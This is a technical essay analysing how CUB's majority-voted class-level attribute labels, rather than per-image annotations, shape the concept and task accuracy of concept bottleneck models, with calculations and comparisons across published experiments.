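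Split votes fit the direction of the disagreements better. No breast colour won a majority for the ditch finch, the invented species from the previous section, so the class-level labels give it none, although a worker marked one in every photograph. Every disagreement about its breast colour is therefore a colour that a worker marked and the class-level labels lack. The same kind of disagreement arises when a worker ticks a second colour that most others left out.

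### Most of the agreement is about absent concepts

Much of the 82% consists of absences that are easy to record. For example, a bird with black wings usually doesn't have yellow or buff ones. Judging the figure therefore requires the base rate, which is the share of all labels that are "absent".

The scores that Koh and colleagues published allow an estimate. The F1 score depends only on T, the share of pairs that a predictor correctly marks as present, and E, the share it gets wrong:

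F1 = 2T / (2T + E), so T = F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1))

Their linear probe had an error rate (E) of 9.3% and an F1 of 0.77, so true positives (T) made up about 15.6% of all labels. If half of its errors were concepts it missed, another 4.7% of the labels are "present", for a total of about 20%. The same calculation for their bottleneck models, with an F1 of 0.92 and an error rate of 3.1% to 3.4%, gives 19% to 21%.

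This is only an estimate, because it treats the F1 score as if it were computed over all the pairs together, while Koh and colleagues describe it as an average. Still, two predictors of very different quality lead to the same answer, which is reassuring. As a rough check, if every species had exactly one value in each of the 28 attribute groups, 28 of the 112 labels, or 25%, would be "present".

Concepts could be present in more than 10% of the photographs on average even with the imbalance of one to nine that Koh and colleagues mention, because averaging ratios gives rare concepts a lot of weight. Suppose one concept is present in half of the photographs (one to one) and another in an eighteenth of them (one to 17). The ratios average one to nine, but the concepts are present in 28% of the photographs on average.

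Even the most common value of an attribute can be absent from most birds. *DiConStruct* (2024), which presents a method for explaining black-box models, kept only the most common value in each of CUB's 28 attribute groups. Black eyes had a prevalence of 84%, but black backs only 29% and black napes 26%.

If 20% of the class-level labels are "present", the agreement and direction figures determine the rest. For an average photograph, the 112 concepts divide up roughly like this:

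| | Class-level label: present | Class-level label: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Worker marked present | 15 | 13 |
| Worker marked absent | 7 | 77 |

The two sets of labels match on 92 concepts, but 77 of those are concepts that both mark as absent. The worker marked 28 concepts as present, and the class-level labels include only 15 of them, a little over half. That share would be about 40% if the base rate of "present" were 15%, and about 60% if it were 25%.

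The workers, who looked at the photographs, match 82% of the class-level labels. Always answering "absent" would match about 80%. Two sets of labels with these proportions of "present" would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so the actual agreement is about halfway between chance and a perfect match.

### What a concept accuracy of 95% means

Saralajew and colleagues trained a plain joint bottleneck and a CEM on the class-level labels, and both reached a concept accuracy of about 95%. Always predicting "absent" would give 80%, so the models closed about three quarters of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy.

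In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024), all of the concept-based models made 15 or more concept mistakes on about half of the CUB images. The paper judges this to be about as good as random guessing because the labels are so sparse. With the usual 112 concepts, 15 mistakes would still be a concept accuracy of 87%, so the raw percentage can be misleading. The paper's judgment is a little harsh if 20% of the labels are "present", since always answering "absent" would then make about 22 mistakes per image.

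A model with 95% concept accuracy differs from the class-level labels on about six concepts per photograph, while the worker who described that photograph differs from them on about 20. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model that followed the evidence in each image would score only about 82%. On their account, a model can score much higher only by predicting traits typical of the species, including ones the photograph doesn't show.

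That would be right if the workers always recorded what is visible, but some of their answers are mistakes. Suppose 20 photographs all show a grey wing and four of the workers call it brown. A model that detects grey in every photograph matches the class-level label all 20 times, while the workers match it 16 times, even though the model uses no cue to the species.

A model that correctly labeled what each photograph shows could therefore score above 82%. We can't tell from CUB how much higher, because only one worker labeled each photograph and we don't know how many of the disagreements are workers' mistakes. The model would still score below 100%, because some parts are hidden and birds of the same species vary. A score of 95% is a reason to suspect that a model relies on cues to the species, but proving this requires testing which parts of the image the model uses.

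### Which labels are closer to the truth?

Marcou and colleagues call the class-level values "ground-truth concept labels", and most of the field treats them that way. A good argument for this is that a field guide also describes the species rather than any one photograph of it, and a crow has legs even when grass hides them. Voting also cancels out workers' independent mistakes.

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) provide some support in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*. They asked 89 people to describe two CUB photographs each, covering all 28 attribute groups and giving a probability for every value they thought plausible. They checked these answers against the original CUB annotations, averaged over each species. They judged the averages "a suitable approximation to ground truth" and much less noisy than the new answers, though not definitive. Concept models had got about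 half of the photographs wrong, so the new answers may be noisier than usual.

Unlike the voted labels, their averages usefully preserve how often an attribute appears in a species' photographs. If 40% of the photographs show a black crown, the average is 40%, but the voted label is "absent".

Participants also rarely chose "buff", even where it was the right word, and neither voting nor averaging would fix this mistake in the new answers. Collins and colleagues also found that participants gave substantial probability to attributes that the filtering had excluded from the standard set of 112, so that set may leave out things that people notice in the pictures.

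The main objection to class-level labels is that concept scores are supposed to show a user what the model detected in a particular photograph. If the tern in the photograph has a white belly and the model predicts black underparts, the score is wrong for that purpose, even if black underparts are typical of the species.

In a test that bears on both positions, Saralajew and colleagues trained models on one set of labels and scored them against the other. They tested the CEM, the plain bottleneck, and a restricted bottleneck that has to score each concept from a small patch of the image.

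| Model | Trained on | Accuracy on class-level labels | Accuracy on instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | Class-level | 94.9% | 81.2% |
| CEM | Instance-level | 84.1% | 79.8% |
| Plain bottleneck | Class-level | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| Plain bottleneck | Instance-level | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Restricted bottleneck | Class-level | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Restricted bottleneck | Instance-level | 77.7% | 74.8% |

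The best evidence for denoising is in the last column. All three models predicted the workers' answers better after training on the class-level labels than after training on the answers themselves. The difference is only about one point for the CEM and the plain bottleneck, but five for the restricted bottleneck. If the voted labels were mostly an artefact, training on them shouldn't help a model predict what individual people recorded.

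All three models trained on instance-level labels scored higher on the class-level labels than on the instance-level ones. This is weak evidence that they learned the pattern beneath the workers' random mistakes, since the class-level labels are easier to match because fewer of them are "present". By the estimate above, always answering "absent" scores about 80% on the class-level labels and 75% on the instance-level ones. The CEM beats that by about four points on the class-level labels and five on the instance-level ones, so the apparent advantage disappears.

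The same results also support the objection. The CEM and the plain bottleneck lose nearly 14 points when the workers' answers replace the class-level labels, and end up at 81%. Copying the class-level labels for the right species would score 82%. A model could therefore get these scores by recognising the species and filling in its usual traits, without checking the wing or the belly. A model would have to score clearly above 82% on the instance-level labels to show through accuracy alone that it detects what is particular to a photograph, and none of the six does.

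The models also score much lower on the workers' answers when measured by AUC, on which guessing gets 50% however rare the concept is. The models trained and scored on instance-level labels get between 64% and 70%, while the CEM and the plain bottleneck get about 90% when trained and scored on class-level labels. The drop could come from noise in the workers' answers, from models that don't detect the concepts well, or from both.

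Saralajew and colleagues describe the 82% agreement between the two sets of labels as a structural mismatch. Elsewhere in the paper, they read the cross-label scores of roughly 80% as a sign that the labels are "substantially consistent". The first description is more convincing because of the base rate. The CEM scores 84% instead of 95% on class-level labels when it is trained on instance-level ones, so their suggestion that this training doesn't sacrifice class-level quality is hard to accept.

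Neither set of labels handles hidden parts well. As Shin and colleagues point out, a black tern whose wing is out of view still has a black wing, so it is wrong to record "black wing" as absent. Recording it as present is correct, but nobody can check that against the picture. An accurate label for the photograph would be "not visible", which neither set can record because both allow only zero or one.

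## Why does a species-level concept list give away the species?

Majority voting gives every species in CUB one fixed list of 112 zeros and ones, called its class code. No two species have the same code, so the species and the code can each be looked up from the other. A model can therefore get the concepts right by recognising the species first, and the bottleneck need not reduce accuracy, however poorly the concepts describe the bird in the picture.

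### From species to list and back

Information theory makes the argument exact. Let Y be the species and C the list of concepts. Entropy H measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. For 200 equally common species, H(Y) = log₂ 200 ≈ 7.64 bits.

H(C|Y) is the uncertainty about the list that remains once you know the species. With the workers' original answers it is well above zero, because two photographs of the same species often have different answers. Voting removes those differences:

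H(C|Y) = 0

If all 200 codes differ, the list also settles the species:

H(Y|C) = 0

The information that the concepts and the label share is then

I(C;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C) = 7.64 bits

which is everything there is to know about the label. It is also everything in the list, since H(C) = I(C;Y) + H(C|Y) = 7.64 bits. The 112 labels on a photograph contain no information about it except which species it shows.

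The second equation holds only if every code is different. If a few species shared a code, the concepts would only nearly determine the species. Saralajew and colleagues call the codes unique, and an experiment in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* supports this. Three classifiers (a small neural network, a decision tree and a learner of logical rules) received only the 112 voted labels, without the photographs, and all three had a test accuracy of 1.000 on the 200 species. There are about 29 test photographs per species, so one pair of species with the same code would have caused about 29 mistakes and lowered the accuracy to 0.995.

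The classifiers only had to memorise 200 lists to get a perfect score. The procedure copies the voted labels to the test photographs, so every row of the test set is an exact duplicate of rows in the training set.

In a version of the task with only three albatross species, the learner's rule for the Laysan albatross was a single concept, a white crown. That rule can't fail on the voted labels, because every Laysan albatross is labelled as having a white crown, even if its crown is out of the frame. It would fail on the workers' original answers whenever a branch hid the crown or a worker called it grey.

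Two codes can differ and still be very close. Saralajew and colleagues don't report the distances between codes, but *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), which trains image classifiers to use suggested parts of a picture, gives an example. It identifies the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak as the most similar pair in CUB and finds that their most likely attributes are identical. Birdwatchers tell them apart by the grosbeak's bigger, heavier beak.

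That comparison doesn't use the 112 voted labels, and the perfect classifiers imply that the two voted codes differ somewhere. But they could differ only because a concept got just over half the votes in one species and just under half in the other. One worker's answer could decide that, so two codes can differ on a concept that is the same in both species.

### Voting is responsible, not filtering

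Eight well-chosen yes-or-no concepts could give each of the 200 species in CUB its own code, since they allow 256 different codes. Real bird attributes are far from ideal for this purpose, because many occur together and most are usually absent, but 112 concepts allow about 5 × 10³³ codes, vastly more than the 200 required.

Filtering does not make the labels any more uniform, because it only removes whole attributes. It could make the codes of two species identical by removing the only attributes on which they differed, so if anything, it makes the concepts less able to identify the species.

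Two comparisons support this. Saralajew and colleagues use the same 112 concepts for both sets of labels, so the sets differ only because of voting. *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning* used weaker filters for smaller versions of the task, with 3 to 100 species. These filters kept an attribute if as few as one to seven species had it, and the classifiers still scored 1.000 every time.

Some researchers see the uniform labels as an advantage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, formally defines a concept set as complete when I(Y;X|C), the information that the image X adds about the label Y once you know the concepts C, is close to zero. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) gives all photographs of a species the same concept profile so that the annotations are "truly *complete*" for the task.

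The claim is correct by this definition, but it would be correct for any set of distinct codes. Suppose someone tossed a coin 112 times for each species and recorded the results in columns named "wing colour is black", "bill shape is cone" and so on. The 200 lists would almost certainly all differ, so H(Y|C) would be zero and the image could add no information about the species. The concept set would be formally complete even though it described no bird. Completeness on the voted labels therefore shows that the labelling gives each species a different list, not that a bird's visible attributes are enough to identify it.

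*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* also uses a version of CUB that keeps a random quarter of the concept groups, as an example of an incomplete task. By the formal definition, that version is incomplete if and only if some species share the same code.

This also explains why papers seem to disagree about whether CUB's concepts are complete. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues treated them as complete in 2022, which fits the voted labels. Saralajew and colleagues call CUB a "concept-incomplete setting", which fits what workers recorded for each photograph.

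The coin-toss example resembles a method that machine-learning researchers have used since the 1990s. They give each class an arbitrary string of zeros and ones, called an error-correcting output code, and train a separate yes-or-no predictor for each position. They then pick the class whose string best matches the predictions. The method can work well even though the positions don't mean anything.

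The voted labels for "wing colour is black" divide the 200 species into two groups, and a concept predictor is trained to predict which group a bird belongs to. It can do this by looking at the wing or by recognising the species from the bird's face, and the loss function doesn't distinguish between the two.

### A model that looks the concepts up

Saralajew and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a model could predict the species and then look up that species' concept labels in a table. If its species predictions were always correct, its concept accuracy would be 100%, even if it never detected any wing or leg attributes in the image.

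Any black-box species classifier can be turned into a model that meets the definition of a concept bottleneck. The first part, g, runs the classifier and outputs the 112 concept values that the table lists for the predicted species. The second part, f, converts those values back into the species. The model's final prediction is always the same as the black box's, although f receives only concept values.

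f can be a single linear layer. For each species, the layer gives a weight of +1 to every concept in that species' code and −1 to every other concept, then subtracts the number of concepts in the code. A list that matches the code exactly scores 0, and each mismatch lowers the score by 1, so the species with the best-matching code gets the highest score.

On the voted labels, then, for every black box there is a bottleneck model with exactly the same task accuracy, so using a bottleneck need not reduce accuracy. This would be true even with the coin-toss concepts.

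The lookup model's concept error is also easy to work out. When it gets the species right, all 112 concepts match. When it gets the species wrong, it is wrong on every concept that separates the two species. If d is the average number of those concepts,

concept error = (1 − task accuracy) × d / 112

The black box of Koh and colleagues had a species error of 17.5%. With a lookup table attached, it would have these concept errors:

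| Average number of concepts separating confused species (d) | Concept error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 3.1% |
| 36 | 5.6% |

At d = 20, the lookup model's concept error equals the joint bottleneck model's 3.1%, the best concept score in the 2020 paper. If the species it confuses differ by less than that, its concept error is lower. This comparison is only a calculation, because nobody at the time attached a lookup table to the black box, and the value of d for the black box's mistakes is unknown.

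The last row is a rough ceiling. If about 20% of the voted labels are "present", as estimated in the previous section, two species picked at random differ on at most about 36 concepts on average. If a fifth of all species have a concept, two random species differ on it with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and 0.32 × 112 is about 36. The total is lower if some concepts are more common than others. A black box mostly confuses species that look alike, and those should have more similar codes than a random pair, so its concept accuracy with a table attached would probably be above 94%.

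This weakens Koh and colleagues' case for training on concepts from the start, which rested on the 9.3% concept error of linear probes on their black box. The best way to get the concepts from the black box is to look them up from the species it predicts, and the probes didn't do that. A lookup table would do as badly as the probes only if the species that the black box confuses differed on about 60 concepts, far more than a random pair does. The black box almost certainly had enough information to predict the voted labels much better than the probes did.

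High concept accuracy on these labels is therefore as much a sign of good species recognition as of concepts that match the real ones. A model could predict the attributes from the bird's crown, wings and legs, or it could recognise a Savannah sparrow and output the attribute list for that species. If anything, the scoring favours the second method, which loses no accuracy when the legs are hidden or the bird has unusual plumage.

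Formal measures of leakage can also miss the difference. Espinosa Zarlenga defines task leakage as a concept representation containing more information about the task label than the true concept value does. If a lookup model always picks the right species, each of its concept scores equals the voted concept label. The scores then contain no extra information, so the measured leakage is zero even though every score came from the species.

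### Rounding the scores doesn't help

Saralajew and colleagues note that under class-level labels, a list of concept scores can still identify the species even if every score is rounded to 0 or 1 before it is passed on. They also note that researchers often expect this rounding, which discards the extra information in raw scores, to prevent leakage.

Rounding can only remove information carried by gradations in the scores, and a class code has no gradations. When Saralajew and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict the species from the CEM's concept scores, rounding the scores lowered the probes' accuracy only from 69.7% to 69.5%. For the plain bottleneck, accuracy fell by about 0.6 points.

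A more direct test by Saralajew and colleagues asks how closely a model's output resembles the class codes. For each test photograph, they:

1. rounded the model's 112 concept scores to zeros and ones;
2. counted the positions where the result differed from each of the 200 class codes, a count known as the Hamming distance;
3. picked the species with the smallest count.

This procedure has no weights to train, so it can't learn to exploit quirks in a model's scores. It was applied to a CEM and to the patch-based restricted bottleneck.

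| | CEM | Restricted bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest code belongs to the right species | 70.50% | 45.05% |
| Average distance to the nearest code | 3.93 concepts | 5.35 concepts |

Rounding the CEM's 112 concept scores to zeros and ones, then choosing the species with the nearest code in a table, gives the right species in seven photographs out of ten. This method agrees with the CEM's label predictor in 79.5% of photographs. The label predictor is several points more accurate, so it must be using information that isn't in the rounded scores.

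The distances show that neither model is a pure lookup table, because a lookup table's output would always match some species' code exactly. The CEM's rounded scores differ from the nearest code on about four concepts.

The CEM's mistakes nevertheless follow a pattern. Its concept accuracy of 94.9% means that its scores differ from the right species' code on about 5.7 concepts per photograph, compared with 3.9 for the nearest code. That gap of 1.8 comes entirely from the 29.5% of photographs where the nearest code belongs to a wrong species. In those photographs, the CEM's output must be, on average, about six concepts closer to a wrong species' code than to the right one. The same calculation for the restricted bottleneck gives about ten.

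Independent mistakes would almost never make the predicted concepts match the wrong species better than the right one. Suppose each concept had a 5% chance of being wrong, regardless of the others, and two species differed on 12 concepts. The wrong species would match better only if at least seven of those 12 were wrong, which would happen about once in two million photographs. The CEM's concept mistakes evidently occur in groups that tend to match the code of another species.

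A model that recognised the species and filled in the concepts from it would behave this way, but so could a model that examined each part of the bird. The concept list repeats the same few colours for the crown, nape, back, wings and other parts. If the model mistook brown for grey in poor light, it would make many related mistakes at once, and the result might well resemble the code of a greyer species. The nearest-code test therefore shows that the concept scores contain the species, but not whether the model worked out the species or the concepts first.

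### Fixed lists don't have to mislead, and don't guarantee accuracy

A concept list that determines the label is fine if the concepts are visible in the image. In a dataset of national flags, for example, the concepts might include "has a red stripe" and "has a star". Every French flag would have the same list, and that list could be unique to France. A model could still recognise the country first and infer the concepts from it, and its concept accuracy wouldn't reveal this. But a user who checked the concept scores against a picture of the whole flag would find them correct either way.

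Some CUB photographs hide the bird's legs or show a white-bellied tern. In those cases, a model that predicts the species' usual traits gives different answers from one that describes the bird in the photograph, and it scores higher against the voted labels.

The knee x-rays in the 2020 paper don't have this problem because, as Koh and colleagues point out, two x-rays with the same arthritis grade can have different concepts. H(C|Y) is therefore above zero, and a model that knew only the grade couldn't fill in the concept list. This makes high concept accuracy on the x-rays better evidence that a model has found the bone spurs.

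Fixed lists settle the step from concepts to species, so a bottleneck need not reduce accuracy, but the model still has to predict the list from the photograph. Getting all 112 concepts right is as hard as naming the species, because the full list identifies the species. Predicting concepts first therefore doesn't make a difficult photograph of a sparrow any easier to classify.

Training does not necessarily lead a model to the lookup solution, either. Koh and colleagues trained all their bottleneck models on the same class codes, but every one made more species errors than the black box. The two models in the nearest-code test also had the same 200 codes available, but the one limited to small image patches matched the right code 25 percentage points less often.

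## How far does accuracy fall on the raw, per-image annotations?

The workers' answers about a photograph predict its species much less accurately than the class-level labels do. When Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers only the instance-level labels, the best one classified 37.5% of test photographs correctly, compared with 100% for classifiers given the class-level labels. Switching to instance-level labels reduces accuracy less for models that use the images. In the same audit, a joint bottleneck fell from 72.6% to 58.2% and a CEM from 76.9% to 67.5%.

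### Naming a bird from the workers' answers

Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on the workers' original answers for each photograph, using the 112 standard concepts. Logistic regression adds up one weight per concept for each species. A neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units can also use combinations of concepts, such as a black crown together with a white belly, as can XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. The network reached 37.5% accuracy, XGBoost about 36%, and logistic regression about 32%.

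Guessing would score 0.5%, so the answers contain a lot of information about the species. But the score is far below the 70% or more usually reported for concept models on CUB, and Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the annotations alone can't explain those results.

The paper treats 37% as the centre of a "reference band", not as a ceiling, and an honest model could beat it for several reasons. If a worker ticks the wrong crown colour, the classifier receives the wrong colour, but a model that looks at the photograph can still detect the right one. A concept score can also express that a wing is somewhat grey, which a yes-or-no answer can't. The classifiers had only about 24 training photographs per species, which is not much for a network with about 145,000 weights. They also used only the 112 concepts left after filtering, so their input omitted any worker's label that a bird was red.

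Independent training fits the label predictor to the true annotations. On CUB that predictor is a single linear layer, essentially the logistic regression in this test. An independent bottleneck trained on instance-level labels would therefore score about 32%, the reference accuracy, if its concept predictor reproduced every worker's answers perfectly. It could score higher only if its predictions differed from those answers in ways that helped classification, for example by correcting mistakes.

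Discarding uncertain answers doesn't improve accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues coded answers as +1 for present and −1 for absent, then set any answer below a chosen certainty level to 0. Accuracy was about 35% without the answers marked "not visible" or "guessing", and about 25% with only the "definitely" answers, a filter that removes about 45% of the entries. Answers marked "probably" evidently still help to identify the bird, even if they are wrong more often.

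### Independent mistakes would do less damage

The instance-level labels differ from the class-level ones on about 18% of photograph-concept pairs. A simple calculation suggests that this is not enough noise to explain a low score.

Suppose a worker's answers are the species' class code with each concept flipped independently with probability 0.18. A classifier that knows all the codes picks the nearest one. If two species differ on d concepts, it confuses them when at least half of those d concepts flip, counting ties as errors:

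P(confusion) = sum over k ≥ d/2 of C(d, k) × 0.18ᵏ × 0.82ᵈ⁻ᵏ

Here C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k concepts out of d.

| Concepts on which two species differ (d) | Chance of confusing them |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 6 | 8% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 20 | 0.1% |

The chance of any mix-up is at most the sum of the chances for each rival species. Even if all 199 rivals were 20 concepts away, the classifier would be wrong at most 22% of the time. The best real classifier was wrong 62.5% of the time. If close rivals caused all of those mistakes, a typical species would need at least two rivals only two concepts away, or at least nine that were six away. Some groups of sparrows, warblers and gulls in CUB might be that close, but it seems unlikely that most of the 200 species have enough rivals that close.

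More likely, the noise is worse on the concepts that separate species. By the estimates given earlier, workers contradict about 32% of the "present" labels but only 14% of the "absent" ones. A concept that separates two species is present in one and absent in the other, so its average flip rate is about 23%. That raises the chance of confusing two species that differ in six concepts from 8% to about 14%.

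Near-ties in the vote matter even more. If workers mark a concept in 55% of one species' photographs and 45% of another's, the two species get different labels, but 45% of the workers' answers for each species contradict its label. If all six concepts that separate the two species were this close, the nearest-code classifier would fail to pick the right one of the two more than half the time.

Workers' mistakes are also correlated, as the CEM's are. A worker who mistakes brown for grey on both the crown and the wings flips four labels through one misjudgement, but the calculation treats the four flips as independent.

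The 37.5% is therefore probably due more to ambiguous concepts, linked mistakes among similar species, and the small training set than to the overall rate of disagreement. Saralajew and colleagues don't break the errors down by species, so this is an inference.

### Retraining the models on instance-level labels

Saralajew and colleagues trained a plain joint bottleneck and a CEM on each set of labels. Both models use ResNet-18, and the scores are averages over three runs. Each column uses one set of labels for both training and scoring concepts.

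| | Plain bottleneck, class-level | Plain bottleneck, instance-level | CEM, class-level | CEM, instance-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 72.6% | 58.2% | 76.9% | 67.5% |
| Concept accuracy | 94.8% | 80.2% | 94.9% | 79.8% |
| Concept AUC | 89.4% | 64.0% | 90.2% | 66.6% |

The plain bottleneck loses 14.4 points of task accuracy and so makes about 840 more mistakes on the test set. The CEM loses 9.4 points and makes about 540 more. The standard deviation between runs also rises, from about 0.2 points to about 2.6, but both drops are much larger than that.

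The concept scores get much worse. An AUC of 64% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, and a concept accuracy of 80% is only about five points above what a model would get by always answering "absent".

The plain bottleneck and the CEM predict the workers' answers poorly but predict species surprisingly well. The bottleneck beats the concept-only reference classifier by about 21 points and the CEM beats it by 30, even though that classifier was given the workers' answers. The models may have learned cleaner versions of the concepts than the workers recorded, or they may be passing on information about the species that the concepts don't express.

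The size of the drop also depends on the training recipe. For the plain bottleneck, Saralajew and colleagues set the weight on the concept loss to 3, while Koh and colleagues in effect gave the average concept loss a weight of 1.12. The audit's weight is nearly three times as large as Koh and colleagues' if its code averages the concept losses, and 300 times as large if it sums them. A heavier weight makes a model fit the workers' mistakes more closely, so Koh and colleagues' setting might have produced a smaller drop. The CEM's weight was 1, which may be part of the reason it lost less accuracy than the plain bottleneck.

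The stopping rule may matter too. Saralajew and colleagues kept the version of each model with the best concept accuracy on held-out photographs. With noisy labels, that version may not be the best at recognising species.

### Earlier attempts with the raw attributes

Few other papers have trained concept bottlenecks on CUB's original answers. *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (2020) used all 312 attributes and kept the certainty scores. It put each answer on a seven-step scale from 0 (definitely absent) to 1 (definitely present), with "not visible" at 0.5. A ResNet-152 learned to predict these values, and a three-layer network predicted the species from them.

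The model's top five guesses included the correct species for 39.5% of test photographs. Replacing each answer with the average for the species raised the figure to 49.3%. Averaging is like a softer version of majority voting, since every photograph of a species still gets the same list of attribute values.

The paper's reason for averaging is that a photograph's setting can mislead the worker. In one picture of a pelagic cormorant, the worker marked the back and upper tail as definitely green, apparently because of the colour of the image and its reflections. The species averages for those two attributes were 0.12 and 0.07, and the model trained on averages predicted 0.11 and 0.16. Those predictions are almost certainly closer to the truth than the worker's labels.

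Both scores are low for top-five accuracy. With voted labels, the top prediction of Koh and colleagues' sequential model was the correct species 75.7% of the time, so the 2020 debiasing model must have been weak for other reasons too. The 9.8-point gain is more informative than either score, but it has two possible sources. Averaging removes mistakes like the green cormorant, and it also gives each species its own list of attribute values, in decimals instead of zeros and ones.

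Shin and colleagues also trained on CUB without the vote. They replaced the usual single-layer label predictor with a two-layer network, to learn more complicated links between concepts and species, and searched again for the best training settings. They still described the improvement from voting as dramatic, though they published the comparison as curves rather than numbers.

They had seen the same effect in synthetic data. They generated 100 classes with fixed concept lists, each class differing from its closest neighbour on only two concepts, and then flipped individual values at random. The more the values varied within a class, the more often the model predicted the wrong class, even after they replaced all its concept predictions with the true values. Variation within a class can therefore reduce accuracy even without annotation mistakes.

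### Adding noise on purpose

Researchers can control the amount of noise exactly by flipping some of the class-level labels. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped each concept label independently with a fixed probability and trained Inception-v3 with the three standard schemes.

They report that 10% noise causes "a 16.6% drop in accuracy" on CUB and that 30% noise causes a 51% decline. Both figures are percentage points. The accuracy of their independently trained model fell from 74.3% with clean labels to 57.7% with 10% noise and 23.3% with 30% noise, relative losses of 22% and 69%. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, 30% noise lowered the same type of model's accuracy by only about nine points.

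The other training schemes held up better:

| Labels flipped | Task accuracy, independent | Task accuracy, sequential | Task accuracy, joint | Concept accuracy, independent and sequential | Concept accuracy, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 75.2% | 93.8% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 59.3% | 69.2% | 91.6% | 78.4% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 47.0% | 59.8% | 89.1% | 67.6% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 50.1% | 85.4% | 57.3% |

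A 10% flip rate makes much more than 10% of the "present" labels wrong, because most concepts are absent. If 20% of labels are originally "present", flipping a tenth of all labels makes 8% of the total falsely "present" and leaves 18% correctly "present", so nearly a third of the "present" labels are wrong.

Independent and sequential training use the same kind of concept predictor, with the same concept accuracy, but at 30% noise their species accuracy differs by almost 24 points. Nearly half of the widely quoted 51-point drop therefore comes from how the label predictor was trained. A concept predictor trained on labels that are wrong 30% of the time tends to give less confident scores, and only the sequential label predictor was trained on such scores.

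Joint training is the least robust to noise when predicting concepts, even though it is the most robust when predicting species. At 40% noise, the joint model names half of the birds correctly but gets about 48 of the 112 concepts wrong, whereas always answering "absent" would get only about 22 wrong. The model therefore isn't recognising birds from an accurate description of them, and its task accuracy alone wouldn't reveal that its explanations had become useless.

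Park and colleagues also changed the species labels of some training photographs at random. These errors did little damage by themselves, while wrong concept labels alone did almost as much as both kinds of error together. Park and colleagues attribute this to the label predictor being too simple to memorise mislabelled species. A more basic reason is that their main experiments use independent training, in which the concept predictor never receives the species labels, so mistakes in those labels can't affect it. The result may not carry over to joint training.

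At 20% noise, accuracy was 66% on about 23% of the concepts, the vulnerable ones, and 99% on the others. Park and colleagues suggest that the vulnerable concepts are more ambiguous, but random flips affect clear and ambiguous concepts equally often. A typical species has 20% of the concepts, which is close to the vulnerable share, so the vulnerable concepts may be largely the "present" ones, which a model trained on noisy labels stops predicting. That would also explain why, for 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all vulnerable.

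### Two remedies for noisy labels

Park and colleagues propose training with sharpness-aware minimisation. Each step estimates the small change to the model's weights that would increase the loss the most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss measured after that change. This favours solutions that don't depend on exact weight values, which makes it harder for a model to memorise individual wrong labels. They combine this training with a procedure in which a person corrects the concepts that the model predicts with the least confidence.

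The training method raised the independent model's accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% noise and from 74.3% to 79.0% with clean labels, so the loss caused by noise stayed at about 24 points. The method improves training in general, but these figures don't show that it protects task accuracy against noise.

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss function instead. The method samples a value for each concept from the model's prediction and compares it with the label. If the two match, the model doesn't change. If they differ, training moves the prediction towards the label. The ordinary loss keeps pushing every score towards 0 or 1, even when the model already gives the labelled value the higher probability.

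One test varied the noise with the workers' certainty, flipping 10% of the labels they had marked "definitely", 20% of those marked "probably", and so on up to 40% of those marked "not visible".

| Model | Usual loss, clean | Usual loss, noisy | New loss, clean | New loss, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 75.3% | 73.3% | 80.0% | 79.3% |
| CEM | 80.0% | 70.4% | 80.7% | 75.7% |

Unlike sharpness-aware minimisation, the new loss reduces the drop in accuracy caused by noise. The effect is clearest for the CEM, whose accuracy falls by 5.0 points instead of 9.6. With the usual loss, though, accuracy under noise varies by three to five points between runs.

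Since about 55% of the workers' answers are marked "definitely", this scheme flips somewhere between 14% and 24% of labels, which is close to the real 18% disagreement. Yet the plain bottleneck lost only two points of accuracy under this scheme, compared with 14.4 when Saralajew and colleagues trained it on the actual answers. The CEM lost about the same in both papers. The two papers therefore differ on which model loses less accuracy, and neither drop is likely to be a stable property of the design.

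Artificial noise is a poor substitute for the workers' actual answers. Random flips average out over the 24 training photographs of a species, so its class code can still be recovered. There is no such code to recover when workers disagree about rufous and brown, or when they correctly describe males and females differently. Park and colleagues restricted the flips to groups such as wing colour and found broadly similar losses, but that noise is still random. Neither team tested its remedy on the workers' actual answers.

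### How much do class-level labels inflate accuracy?

A side experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that labeling a species consistently matters more for accuracy than describing it correctly. They asked ChatGPT which of CUB's concepts each species has and trained a bottleneck on the resulting lists. These lists were very different from the standard labels, agreeing with them only 21.8% of the time. That figure can't be a plain count of matching labels, because a list marking every concept "absent" would match about 80%, so the measure presumably focuses on the "present" labels.

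The model trained on the lists with many wrong entries still identified 68.5% of the birds, compared with 74.3% for the standard labels, a drop of 5.8 points. Randomly flipping just 10% of the standard labels, separately for each photograph, had lowered accuracy by 16.6 points. The errors in the lists presumably did less harm because they were the same for every photograph of a species. We would expect this if class-level labels work partly as codes for the species, whether or not they describe the bird.

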